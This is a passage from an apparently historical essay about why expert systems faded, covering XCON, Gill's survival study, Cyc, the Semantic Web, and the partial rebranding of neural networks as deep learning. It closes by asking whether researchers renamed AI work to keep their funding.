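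Estimates of XCON's savings differ. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page, gives $25 million a year, with 80,000 orders processed by 1986 and an accuracy of 95–98%. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Digital boasted of saving more than $40 million a year, but that figure includes a related system. Digital also sold AI products, which gave it a reason to estimate generously.

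By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $150,000 per person, they would have cost less than $9 million a year, well below either estimate of the savings. Digital could therefore afford the maintenance, but few other companies had a single problem worth so much to solve.

### Why companies gave up

Many specialists could not explain how they reached their judgments, so extracting their knowledge was slow and expensive. Engineers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The work continued after a system went into service, because products, regulations and the specialists' own knowledge kept changing. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

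Few people could maintain expert systems. Most of the engineers in Digital's first maintenance group were not AI experts and did not know the language McDermott had used to write XCON. The company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. A smaller firm would have struggled to provide similar training. Companies that bought the software to replace experts had to hire specialists to maintain it, and the shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

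Expert systems were also brittle, in that their answers became unreliable when a case lay at or beyond the edge of their rules. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that they lacked common sense and could not learn. Some dealt with only a small part of a professional's work. Doctors, for example, spend little of their time on diagnosis, so even a good diagnostic program would not save them much time. Several people may handle an airline reservation over a few days, and they most need a shared database. An expert system was useful there only if it worked closely with that database.

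Another problem with the tools was that shells such as Emycin came without rules, and writing the rules was most of the cost of an expert system. Senator argues that customers wanted finished systems for their own industries, not empty shells.

The market fell far short of the forecasts. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reproduces a 1985 projection that annual AI sales would grow from $719 million in 1985 to more than $4.2 billion in 1990, with expert systems accounting for only $810 million of the 1990 total and specialised computers for almost twice as much. In 1995 Grandon Gill wrote that a predicted $4 billion market had proved smaller "by an order of magnitude", which means it was roughly a tenth of the forecast.

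### Gill's follow-up study

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995, *MIS Quarterly*) followed up the first wave of commercial expert systems. Gill used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the applications in a catalogue compiled in 1987, and collected detailed information on each. Most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, but about a third continued to thrive.

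The most surprising finding was that technical or economic failure did not explain why so many had short lives. The main reasons were managerial:

- The intended users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The project ran into trouble when it passed from development to maintenance.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

Two of these reasons, the loss of developers and the difficult move to maintenance, fit Digital's early experience with XCON. A change of priorities could include a budget cut, so the loss of enthusiasm for AI may have contributed. But a shortage of money alone would not explain why users rejected a system or its developers left.

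Gill's result has two weaknesses as evidence about the technique. A catalogue of commercial applications probably left out many projects that had failed early, so the survival rate for all expert systems may have been lower than a third. Gill also did not compare them with ordinary business software of the same age, which companies replace too, so it is hard to say how much worse expert systems did.

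People were still building expert systems when the boom ended. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later. The dates are late partly because of the delay between building a system and writing about it.

### Eight systems at Nokia

A program can also survive while losing the expert-system methods inside it. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, traced eight applications that Nokia's research centre had begun between 1986 and 1990:

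| System | Task | What had happened by 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial boilers | Rewritten in C; a spin-off company sold it as Design++ |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface remained in use, rewritten in C++ |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Rewritten in C; another company took it over as Visual Planner |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Mainly experimental use until 1996 |
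| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding information in manuals | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a bank | Possibly still in use |

The three researchers had helped build these systems and chose the most influential and widely used ones, so the table is weak evidence of how often expert systems survived. It is more useful for showing how they changed. RFT's developers had tried to collect the design rules of experienced engineers. They built a prototype fairly easily but could not keep the rules up to date. Nokia Planner's users mostly ignored the automatic scheduling and moved the tasks around by hand on the screen.

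Design++ is a clear case of renaming, since some of the same methods continued in a new product. RFT is closer to abandonment because its rules fell out of use, although part of the program remained in use. Nokia stopped using DXCON, which had configured several hundred deliveries, when its business in fixed telephone exchanges declined. The reputation of AI played no part in that decision.

### The firms that sold the tools

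Senator names four companies as the most noticeable of those that specialised in knowledge engineering. None of them still exists:

| Company | Main tool or business | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Consulting and tools | Its government business became ISX, which Lockheed Martin later acquired; the rest closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| Inference | ART, a tool for writing rules | Acquired in 1999 |
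| Carnegie Group | Consulting and tools | The British firm Logica acquired it in 1998 |
| IntelliCorp | KEE, a tool for building expert systems | Sold its assets to Tricentis in 2019 |

All four companies lasted more than ten years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, though not all of them kept selling the same thing. IntelliCorp moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from units that combine data with the operations on it. Software Memories' *AI memories*, by an industry analyst who had followed these companies, calls this a better fit for IntelliCorp's product.

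The move was also technically natural. Since the 1970s, AI researchers had used "frames" to describe types of object, with default values and procedures attached. A frame for "truck" could inherit everything in the frame for "vehicle" and add a load limit. Object-oriented languages developed around the same time and work in much the same way. Haigh remembers learning about inheritance in AI classes rather than programming classes. Programmers still use inheritance every day without calling it AI, but the two fields developed it in parallel, so expert systems deserve only part of the credit.

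ART's methods outlived the company that sold it. According to Senator, ART was derived from OPS5, a language from the same family as the one McDermott had used for XCON, and in turn influenced CLIPS, which NASA developed in the mid-1980s. CLIPS stands for "C Language Integrated Production System", and "production" is an older word for an if-then rule, so the technique stayed in use under its old name.

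Some firms also prospered while still using the name "expert system". Gensym, founded in 1986, had revenues of $36 million around 2000 from AI products and services that included its expert-system shell, G2. Gaines describes how the drug company Eli Lilly used G2 to monitor its fermentation tanks. Within a few weeks, Phil, the specialist in charge, was satisfied that the system reached the same conclusions he did. Colleagues called it "Phil in a box". It saved him 40 hours a month and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain. He took early retirement in 1993.

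### Business rules, databases and network security

In the 1990s many companies divided their software into a user interface, a database, and a middle layer that contained company policies, such as "if an order exceeds the customer's credit limit, send it to a manager". People called the middle layer "business logic" or "business rules". Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that this was the basic idea of expert systems under a new brand.

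Neuron Data, which had sold an expert-system shell called Nexpert, later became Blaze Software and used the modelling tools it had developed for Nexpert to supply business rules. This fits the common story that expert-system technology was renamed after investment fell. But lost funding was not the only possible reason for the change, since companies were reorganising their software at the time and needed something for the middle layer.

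Some suppliers denied the connection. The founder of Rule Machines Corporation insisted that business rules were not expert systems but a way for managers to state in "business speak" what the software should do. There was some truth in this. Many business rules came from tax codes and procedure manuals, so nobody had to interview a specialist. Companies therefore kept the part of the technique that worked and avoided much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

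Senator says that Oracle and other suppliers also added rule-based processing to their database programs. A database rule might, for example, order more stock whenever the number of items falls below ten. Senator concludes that wider technologies incorporated what expert systems had offered. This looks like absorption, but similar rules don't prove that database engineers took the idea from expert systems.

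The evidence for network security is thinner. Haigh says only, in one sentence, that rule-based automation was central to the field as it emerged. A firewall, which decides what traffic may enter a network, applies if-then rules, such as blocking all messages from a certain address. But such rules often don't require chaining or an expert's hidden knowledge, so security products absorbed at most the general approach.

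Gaines, whose earlier work helped inspire the fuzzy steam engine, called this kind of disappearance "the Michie effect", after Donald Michie. Once people understand how a solution works, they stop regarding it as intelligent and treat it as ordinary data processing. Gaines saw this as a sign of achievement. His view fits Nexpert, whose tools remained in use, but not the many systems in Gill's study that went out of service.

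### What the titles of papers show

A decline in the name is easier to measure than the fate of the technique. Senator counted the words "expert" and "knowledge" in the titles of papers at Innovative Applications of AI, a conference that began in 1989 and accepted only systems already in use:

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
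| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The yearly numbers are too small to show a trend, so the figures here combine four years at a time. "Expert" appeared in 24% of titles from 1989 to 1992 and in 22% from 1993 to 1996, so people who had built working systems were not clearly avoiding the word. "Knowledge" fell from 22% to 15%, though one would expect it to rise if it had been replacing "expert".

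Over the same years, expert systems disappeared from paper titles at the main AAAI conference, which focused more on research. *NLP Meets the World* reports the researcher James Hendler's view that AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems even though they succeeded in industry. The contrast between the two conferences fits this view, but the new conference had also drawn papers about applications away from the main one.

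Even during the boom, titles were an unreliable guide to which papers were about expert systems. At the 1982 AAAI conference, 23 papers described applications, but only four had "expert" in the title. The 1984 conference put six papers in its expert-systems category, and only two used the term. Other names were already in use by then. At a workshop in May 1983, a speaker named Hayes-Roth referred to "knowledge-based expert systems or, simply, knowledge systems". The broader name was useful because it did not imply that a program would perform as well as an expert.

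*Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023) estimates that expert systems fell from 17.42% of machine learning publications at their peak in the 1990s to about 1.53% in recent years. The literature grew enormously over that time, so the number of papers on expert systems will have fallen by much less than these percentages suggest.

From the early 1990s to the early 2010s, researchers largely abandoned one part of expert systems, the work on how a program could explain its conclusions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) calls this period an "Explainability Winter". A few groups applied the older explanation methods to other kinds of program.

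### Why relational databases lasted

Relational databases make a useful comparison because they began much as expert systems did. A relational database keeps records in tables that people can combine, for example to list every unpaid order from Ohio. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that people at first doubted that either technique was practical. Researchers then built impressive prototypes, start-ups with close ties to universities sold the software, and pioneers of both techniques won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The crucial database research was done at IBM and Berkeley. Oracle, the best-known database company, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

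Haigh attributes the difference to skills, since most companies could not build up the staff they needed to use expert systems well. Senator's point about empty shells also helps to explain it but is incomplete, because databases came empty too. A company that bought a database already had lists of customers, orders and employees that clerks could type in, while the content of an expert system was in the heads of a few busy specialists. A database was also useful to almost every department, whereas a set of rules for configuring computers was useful only for that task.

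### Cyc

Some researchers thought expert systems were brittle because they contained too little knowledge about ordinary life. In the 1980s Doug Lenat, formerly of Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, began a project called Cyc (from "encyclopedia") to write down the common knowledge a program would need before it could learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years.

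The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies, paid for Cyc. Haigh writes that Lenat received 400 researchers and more than $500 million. That many people working on Cyc would have put in the estimated 2,000 person-years of work in only five years, so these figures may describe the whole consortium.

Lenat's team never reached its goal, partly because it found it impossible to make so much knowledge consistent. The plan for Cyc to teach itself by reading also failed. When MCC, Cyc's original backer, began to fall apart in 1994, the project moved under the same name to a private company, which was still developing and licensing it thirty years later. By then Cyc had 30 million rules.

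### The Semantic Web and knowledge graphs

The Semantic Web offered a way to share such knowledge without putting it all in one place. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and two colleagues proposed in 2001 that website owners describe their content in three-part statements, such as "Helsinki – is the capital of – Finland". Programs would draw conclusions from these statements using rules, such as one stating that a person's female parent is that person's mother. Software agents would use the statements and rules to arrange meetings or make purchases for people.

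This is why Pitkäranta and Hyvönen call the Semantic Web a "forgotten wave" of AI. The proposal for it has more than 30,000 citations, and a Google Scholar search for "Semantic Web" in March 2025 returned 3.41 million results, compared with 7.25 million for "artificial intelligence".

Those search totals probably exaggerate the size of the wave. The same method gave 5.94 million results for "software agents", but searches for the exact phrase found only about 85,000 results from 1970 to 2024. The citations are better evidence that the Semantic Web was a large research field.

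Ora Lassila, who co-wrote the Semantic Web proposal, suggested in a 2024 talk that researchers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because of its bad reputation. If so, the Semantic Web was partly a renaming. But Lassila was looking back more than twenty years, and the new name also described something new, since earlier expert systems had not drawn on statements from all over the web.

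The full plan failed partly because its logical languages were complicated and rested on different assumptions from ordinary databases. If an airline's database has no record of a flight, a program normally treats the flight as nonexistent. Under the rules of the Semantic Web, a missing record does not settle whether the flight exists. Agents also had no good way to understand ordinary text, so they depended on people to describe web pages for them.

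Search companies adopted expert systems' method of describing facts in widely used products, but mostly left out the elaborate logic. Google fills the information boxes beside its search results from a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts about people, places and things. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen report that many knowledge graphs follow Semantic Web standards, and that companies use machine learning to extract the facts and match them to the right names. Many websites also help search engines read their content by labelling it with a simple shared vocabulary called schema.org.

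The field has kept its name as well, and Lassila gave the 2024 talk at the 23rd International Semantic Web Conference. The term was most common in books between 2005 and 2010, according to Google's word counts. Its use then declined while interest in AI was recovering, so an AI winter is a poor explanation for the decline.

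## Was machine learning a new name for artificial intelligence?

By the 2000s, researchers used "machine learning" as the name for many methods that newspapers now call AI. If AI researchers had picked it as a safer label after the expert-system market collapsed, we would expect to find mostly the same people doing mostly the same work under both names.

### A term older than "artificial intelligence"

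The term "machine learning" is about two years older than "artificial intelligence", which dates from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. People often credit Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, with coining "machine learning" in 1959, but *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) cites a textbook and a conference paper that used it in 1953.

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) gave the term a famous example, a program that looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces. The program improved partly by storing positions with their scores. If a stored position turned up three moves ahead in a later game, its score already took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It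 could also choose which features to use and adjust their weights. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat Samuel.

Samuel hoped that learning would eventually spare programmers from specifying every detail. He distinguished his method from a "neural-net approach", which might one day produce general-purpose learning machines but was far from practical. His method needed new programming for every task, but it worked on existing computers. From early on, then, "machine learning" covered both neural networks and quite different techniques.

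### Pattern recognition as a separate community

Other researchers wanted machines to read letters, spot missiles or interpret electrocardiograms. They called their subject pattern recognition, and *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) traces today's machine learning to them rather than to AI.

In 1955, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told a conference session on "Learning Machines" how a computer might distinguish printed As from Os. It would try different sequences of operations on labelled images and keep those whose results separated the two letters, rather than compare each image with an ideal A. In the same session, Allen Newell, who became a leader of symbolic AI, discussed chess. According to Mendon-Plasek's 2021 lecture on creativity in early machine learning, Newell recalled in 1982 that machine learning researchers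 had already split by 1955 from those who "became the AI community".

The two groups also had different training and funding. Many pattern-recognition researchers were electrical engineers, and their sponsors usually wanted a company laboratory such as Bell or IBM to solve a particular military problem. ARPA funded the university AI laboratories with far fewer conditions. Selfridge and Dinneen did some of their research during lunch because colleagues regarded it as applied engineering that would not advance a career.

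Researchers in pattern recognition had trouble measuring their progress. At SRI, John Munson trained a program on characters that 12 people had printed by hand and tested it on the writing of four others. It recognised 80% of the characters, but Munson warned that such scores depended heavily on how a team had collected and cleaned its data. Researchers borrowed a partial remedy from statistics, the loss function, which assigns a penalty to each wrong decision. Whether a program read letters or examined fingerprints, learning could then mean adjusting it to reduce its average penalty, as programmers still do when they train neural networks.

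The division was not absolute. ARPA paid for some work on handwriting, and according to 37steps' *AI and PR*, an account by pattern-recognition specialists, early meetings attracted people from both fields, many of whom were comfortable with either name. AI also included machine learning research, as the panel at the 1984 AAAI conference shows, but this research was mostly symbolic. Yann LeCun, later a leading neural-network researcher, told Tom Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning* (2026) that when he looked for a doctoral supervisor in France in the early 1980s, the few machine learning specialists he found worked on symbolic methods.

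### How neural networks left the textbooks

Neural networks were originally part of AI. The Dartmouth proposal listed "neuron nets" as a topic, and in the late 1950s the US military paid Frank Rosenblatt to build the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine with a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights. Its training procedure adjusted the weights after mistakes and was guaranteed to find a set that solved the problem if one existed.

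Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book that the Perceptron could not solve many problems, whatever its weights, because it had only one layer of them. They did not show that networks with more layers had the same limits, or that nobody could train them, though Geoffrey Hinton thinks they implied it. Hinton, who began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, told Vassilis Galanos (2024), in an interview on the history of AI at Edinburgh, that almost everyone there thought the book had proved his subject was nonsense.

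Hinton's supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks himself but switched to symbolic AI at about the time Hinton arrived, partly because he admired a program by Terry Winograd that could discuss toy blocks in English. Hinton repeatedly promised to switch too if his networks did not work within six months, then asked for six more months when they did not.

Textbooks spread this preference to other universities. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Patrick Winston wrote the most widely adopted one and never mentioned neural networks in it, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to train a random network had met with "any degree of success". Textbooks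 omitted neural networks so thoroughly that in 1994 the head of Manchester University's AI group could describe them as the field's most recent success.

Lost funding does not explain this exclusion well. LeCun says neural network research died in the West in the late 1960s, when ARPA was still generous to AI laboratories. The people who ran those laboratories and wrote the textbooks had come to see symbolic AI as more promising. Some researchers in Japan carried on, and when LeCun searched French libraries in about 1980, the only recent work on neural networks he could find was Japanese.

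LeCun also told Mitchell that Perceptron researchers in the West "just changed the name" of their work. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford called it "adaptive filters", which later became essential to modems, and others chose "statistical pattern recognition", which sounded more serious. LeCun was too young to have seen this himself. The term "pattern recognition" was already in use by 1955, so some of these researchers may have moved to an existing field rather than invented a new label.

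### The exclusive-or problem

A simple example of what one layer cannot do is exclusive-or. There are two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and the answer should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A threshold unit, the basic part of the Perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit would have to meet four conditions:

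- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be 0, so t is at least 0.
- When only x is 1, the answer must be 1, so a is greater than t.
- When only y is 1, the answer must be 1, so b is greater than t.
- When both inputs are 1, the answer must be 0, so a + b is no greater than t.

If a and b are each greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can satisfy all the conditions.

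Two "hidden" units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. One fires (outputs 1) when x + y exceeds 0.5, which means that at least one input is 1. The other fires when x + y exceeds 1.5, which means that both are. The output subtracts "both" from "at least one":

| x | y | x + y | At least one (over 0.5) | Both (over 1.5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
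| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here a person chose the thresholds. For larger problems the network has to learn its hidden units from examples, and Rosenblatt's procedure could not do this. Training data give the right answer for the output but not for the hidden units, so it is unclear which of them caused a mistake. Threshold units make this harder because a small change in a weight usually has no effect, but sometimes flips the answer.

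### Backpropagation

Backpropagation overcomes both difficulties. It uses units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1, so a small change in any weight slightly changes the final error. The program runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples.

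Suppose the output is 0.3 too high. One hidden unit is connected to the output with a weight of 0.5. At its present level, its own output rises by 0.2 for each unit of input. If the error is half the square of the difference, and the output simply adds up what the hidden units send it, the effect of a weight leading into this hidden unit from an input of 1 is:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.03

The number is positive, so raising the weight would increase the error, and the program lowers the weight slightly. It would raise the weight instead if the connection to the output had a weight of −0.5.

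David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a 1986 article in *Nature*. Hinton acknowledges in Mitchell's *Machine Learning* that several groups had invented it, and says that his own group showed what it could do. He trained a network on 104 of 112 facts about family relationships to predict, for example, who somebody's father was. The network represented each person with six numbers. It learned to use them to encode features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family, although nobody had specified these features.

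Hinton and his colleagues thought they could now solve everything. He now believes they mainly lacked data and computing power, though they also needed better units and other refinements. In his first years at Edinburgh, about 40 researchers had shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. Computers were much better by 1988, but LeCun still considered about 7,000 images of handwritten digits a huge collection. Hinton is speaking in hindsight, after his approach succeeded, but his explanation fits what happened next, since backpropagation succeeded first where there were large collections of examples.

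### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM became interested in speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted new uses for its mainframes. ARPA was then funding speech research as part of AI, and many AI researchers thought a program would need extensive knowledge of language and the world. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used statistics instead. Its hidden Markov model estimated how likely each word was to follow another and used those estimates to choose between words that sounded alike.

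Suppose a recording fits "right" and "write" equally well, and the previous word was "turn". If "turn right" is 200 times as common as "turn write" in the training text, the program chooses "right" without using any rules of grammar. For a whole sentence, it looks for the sequence of words that best combines a match to the sounds with the likelihood of each word following the one before it.

This required a lot of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM had transcribed 100 million words of legal documents while defending itself in an antitrust case, and Jelinek's group used them for training. By 1984, according to Communications of the ACM, the group's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied similar methods to machine translation, which had lost most of its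 American funding after the ALPAC report. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy dictation software for home computers.

IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI. The stigma of an AI winter cannot explain this, because the group was already at work in the 1970s and had its 5,000-word system at the height of the expert-system boom. The statistical approach was also a change of technique, not just a new name.

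Statistical methods later entered AI itself. In *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950-1995*, Mendon-Plasek (2022) argues that much of AI was reinvented as machine learning in the late 1980s and early 1990s because its researchers came to value large data sets, not because machine learning performed better. This is the best support for the idea that machine learning took AI's place, but speech recognition doesn't fit the argument well. Hinton, who taught with Newell at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, told Galanos that the success of hidden Markov models troubled Newell. Newell thought them crude, yet they recognised speech better than elaborate symbolic systems because they could learn.

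### Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought probability into AI without leaving the field. He had been an expert on search, a core topic of symbolic AI, before he developed Bayesian networks in the mid-1980s. These diagrams link causes to effects and attach probabilities to the links.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cars that come to a garage have a flat battery. Dim headlights occur in 90 of those cars and 45 of the other 900. If a car has dim headlights, the probability of a flat battery therefore rises from 10% to 90 ÷ 135, or about 67%. A Bayesian network does such calculations for many connected facts at once. It can also show that two symptoms have a common cause, whereas Mycin's certainty factors treated every rule as separate evidence.

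Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks had "intelligent systems" in its title, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig featured probability prominently in their 1995 AI textbook. So during the AI winter the field adopted a new technique under its existing name, contrary to the common story that it renamed its old techniques. LeCun points out that early Bayesian networks did not learn, because people had to build them largely by hand. Specialists in Bayesian networks and machine learning began working together after meeting at a workshop in Snowbird, Utah.

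### Cheques, conferences and data mining

Neural-network researchers had set up their own meetings by then. The most important was the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), which began in 1987, the year the Lisp machine market collapsed. Many of its participants had never thought of themselves as AI researchers. Even in 2011, when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, few were interested.

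The best-known early application of neural networks came from Bell Labs, which LeCun joined in October 1988. His convolutional networks used the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so they could learn a pattern in one corner and recognise it in another. Within two months they were reading handwritten digits from postcodes better than any previous method tried on the same images. In 1996 the American firm NCR built the technology into cheque-reading machines for banks.

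This success did not protect the research. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, split up the same year, and LeCun's group lost its connection to the engineers who had turned its work into products. The patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, LeCun says, nobody knew what such a network was. By then researchers had lost interest in the subject. LeCun spent about five years working on compressing images of documents, while the banks' machines kept using his technique, and returned to neural networks in 2002.

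Neural networks had also become less popular within machine learning. Researchers turned to Bayesian networks and to support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Some of LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs had developed support vector machines. LeCun told Mitchell that neural networks worked better but that researchers preferred methods with a more satisfying theory. KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), a summary of an earlier interview with LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says more modestly that easier methods did as well or better on many problems in the 1990s. If so, researchers had a good practical reason to switch.

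"Data mining" became another popular name in the 1990s. It meant searching large databases for useful patterns. A bank could use records of past loans to train a decision tree, a series of questions about things like income and missed payments that best separates customers who repaid from those who did not. Because "data mining" describes a purpose, the bank could call its use of the tree data mining even if the researcher who designed the tree called it machine learning. The spread of the name is therefore weak evidence that anyone renamed a technique.

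### How neural networks became "deep learning"

By the late 1990s, it was hard to publish research on neural networks. Bengio, who had worked with LeCun on the cheque reader before moving to Montreal, had to pressure his students to work on the subject. In Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, he recalls that they feared their papers would be rejected, and that reviewers sometimes did reject papers simply because "We don't do neural nets anymore."

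Hinton, LeCun and Bengio then set out to revive interest in neural networks, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2007, NIPS rejected their workshop, so they held an unofficial one with CIFAR's support, and hundreds of people came. LeCun told Mitchell that they had by then "rebranded" their approach as deep learning because neural networks were "a subject of mockery". None of them remembers who thought of the new name.

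This is a clear case of renaming, since the same people continued with much the same technique and one of them has explained why they changed its name. But they were renaming neural networks, not AI, to escape the ridicule of other machine learning researchers. A sudden loss of funding doesn't explain the change either, because CIFAR was paying for their work. Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* credits CIFAR's support with enabling them to build a community. LeCun gave his explanation from memory almost twenty years later, though it matches Bengio's account of the rejected papers.

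LeCun says they also wanted a broader term, for any learning machine with several steps of processing. There was some new technique behind the term. In the mid-2000s the three researchers trained networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data. Each layer learned to detect features in the output of the layer below, and backpropagation then made the final adjustments. This began to give better results on small data sets, but it later proved unnecessary, because ordinary backpropagation could train all the layers together with better units and a few other changes.

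The name annoyed some other specialists. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a neural-network group in Switzerland, complained in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015) that the three had failed to credit the pioneers who started the field half a century earlier. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) also notes that some people called deep learning a rebranding of neural networks, as LeCun himself later did.

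Hinton didn't like the older label either. He told Galanos that in the 1970s, and to some extent in the 1980s, "AI" meant symbolic AI, and neural networks were an opposing approach. When neural networks began to succeed, he tried and failed to stop people from calling them AI. His account makes it unlikely that he was an AI researcher using a safer name for his work.

### Speech, images and AlexNet

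The revival's first major success was in speech recognition. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, used a neural network for the part of a system that identifies sounds. The network was only slightly better than the best existing technology, but that technology had taken many years to develop. Researchers at IBM, Microsoft and Google soon switched to neural networks. Hinton thinks speech came first because DARPA's projects had given the field millions of examples.

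Computer vision specialists took longer to persuade. In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. The network matched or beat the best results and was fifty times as fast as its closest competitor. All three reviewers rejected the paper. LeCun says this was mostly because they had never heard of the method and could not believe it worked so well. One asked why anyone would have a network learn features that a programmer could write by hand.

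In 2012, Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Programs could make five guesses for each picture. The best conventional systems were wrong about 25% of the time, while the students' network, AlexNet, was wrong only 15% or 16% of the time. Krizhevsky had trained it in his bedroom on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many calculations at once. Hinton had told a NIPS audience in 2009 that these chips made such programs run about thirty times as fast.

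AlexNet also had new features, though backpropagation and convolutional networks dated from the 1980s. Its units output zero for negative totals and passed positive ones on unchanged, which made deep networks easier to train. During training it randomly switched off some of its units, a method called dropout that keeps a network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Hinton estimates that dropout accounted for about one percentage point of a total gain of nine or ten.

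### Old methods, new methods and new names

The largest change in neural networks between 1986 and 2012 was probably that more data, faster chips and a series of refinements improved an old technique. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because AlexNet combined them all. Hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and support vector machines departed further from AI laboratories' earlier work, and a change of name cannot account for them.

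"Machine learning" was not a new name for artificial intelligence, although "deep learning" was partly a new name for neural networks. Researchers were using both "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, often for different work, and many of the people whose methods eventually succeeded had spent decades outside AI or opposed to it. Some AI researchers may have chosen "machine learning" in the 1990s because it sounded safer, but they would have been joining an established field whose main techniques would have existed without them.

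## Did researchers rename their work to keep their funding?

Machine learning had its own history, but AI researchers could still have borrowed its name, or some other, to make a grant proposal look safer. Many accounts of the AI winters say they did. This is a claim about motive, so a list of new names isn't enough to support it. The best evidence would be a written record, made at the time, of why someone chose a name. Later recollections are weaker evidence, and word counts are weaker still.

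### What people remembered

The most quoted testimony is from October 2005, when John Markoff wrote in The New York Times that some computer scientists and software engineers had once avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of "being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". Ten days later, Knight Ridder Newspapers reporter Robert Boyd quoted Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia: "People were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers."

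Both statements are good evidence of a stigma, but neither mentions money. A professor with a secure grant could also have been embarrassed to be associated with AI, which had lost prestige among computer scientists generally. By Haigh's count in Communications of the ACM, sixteen consecutive Turing Award committees, from 1995 to 2010, honoured no AI work.

Two other press reports do concern funding, but from private investors. Alex Castro told The Economist in 2007 that the term "voice recognition" put investors off because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded people of systems that had not lived up to their promises. A year earlier, the Pittsburgh Business Times reported a belief that the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances of raising money. These reports suggest that a label could deter investors from a start-up in the mid-2000s, but they are little evidence about university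 grants in 1990.

Senator writes that research proposals avoid the term "AI" after a boom collapses. Some use invented synonyms such as "machine intelligence" or "automated cognition", and others use related terms such as "decision support" or "optimization". He is describing how booms end in general and cites no actual proposals. Decision support and optimization were established subjects, so some proposals that used those terms may have been describing their contents accurately.

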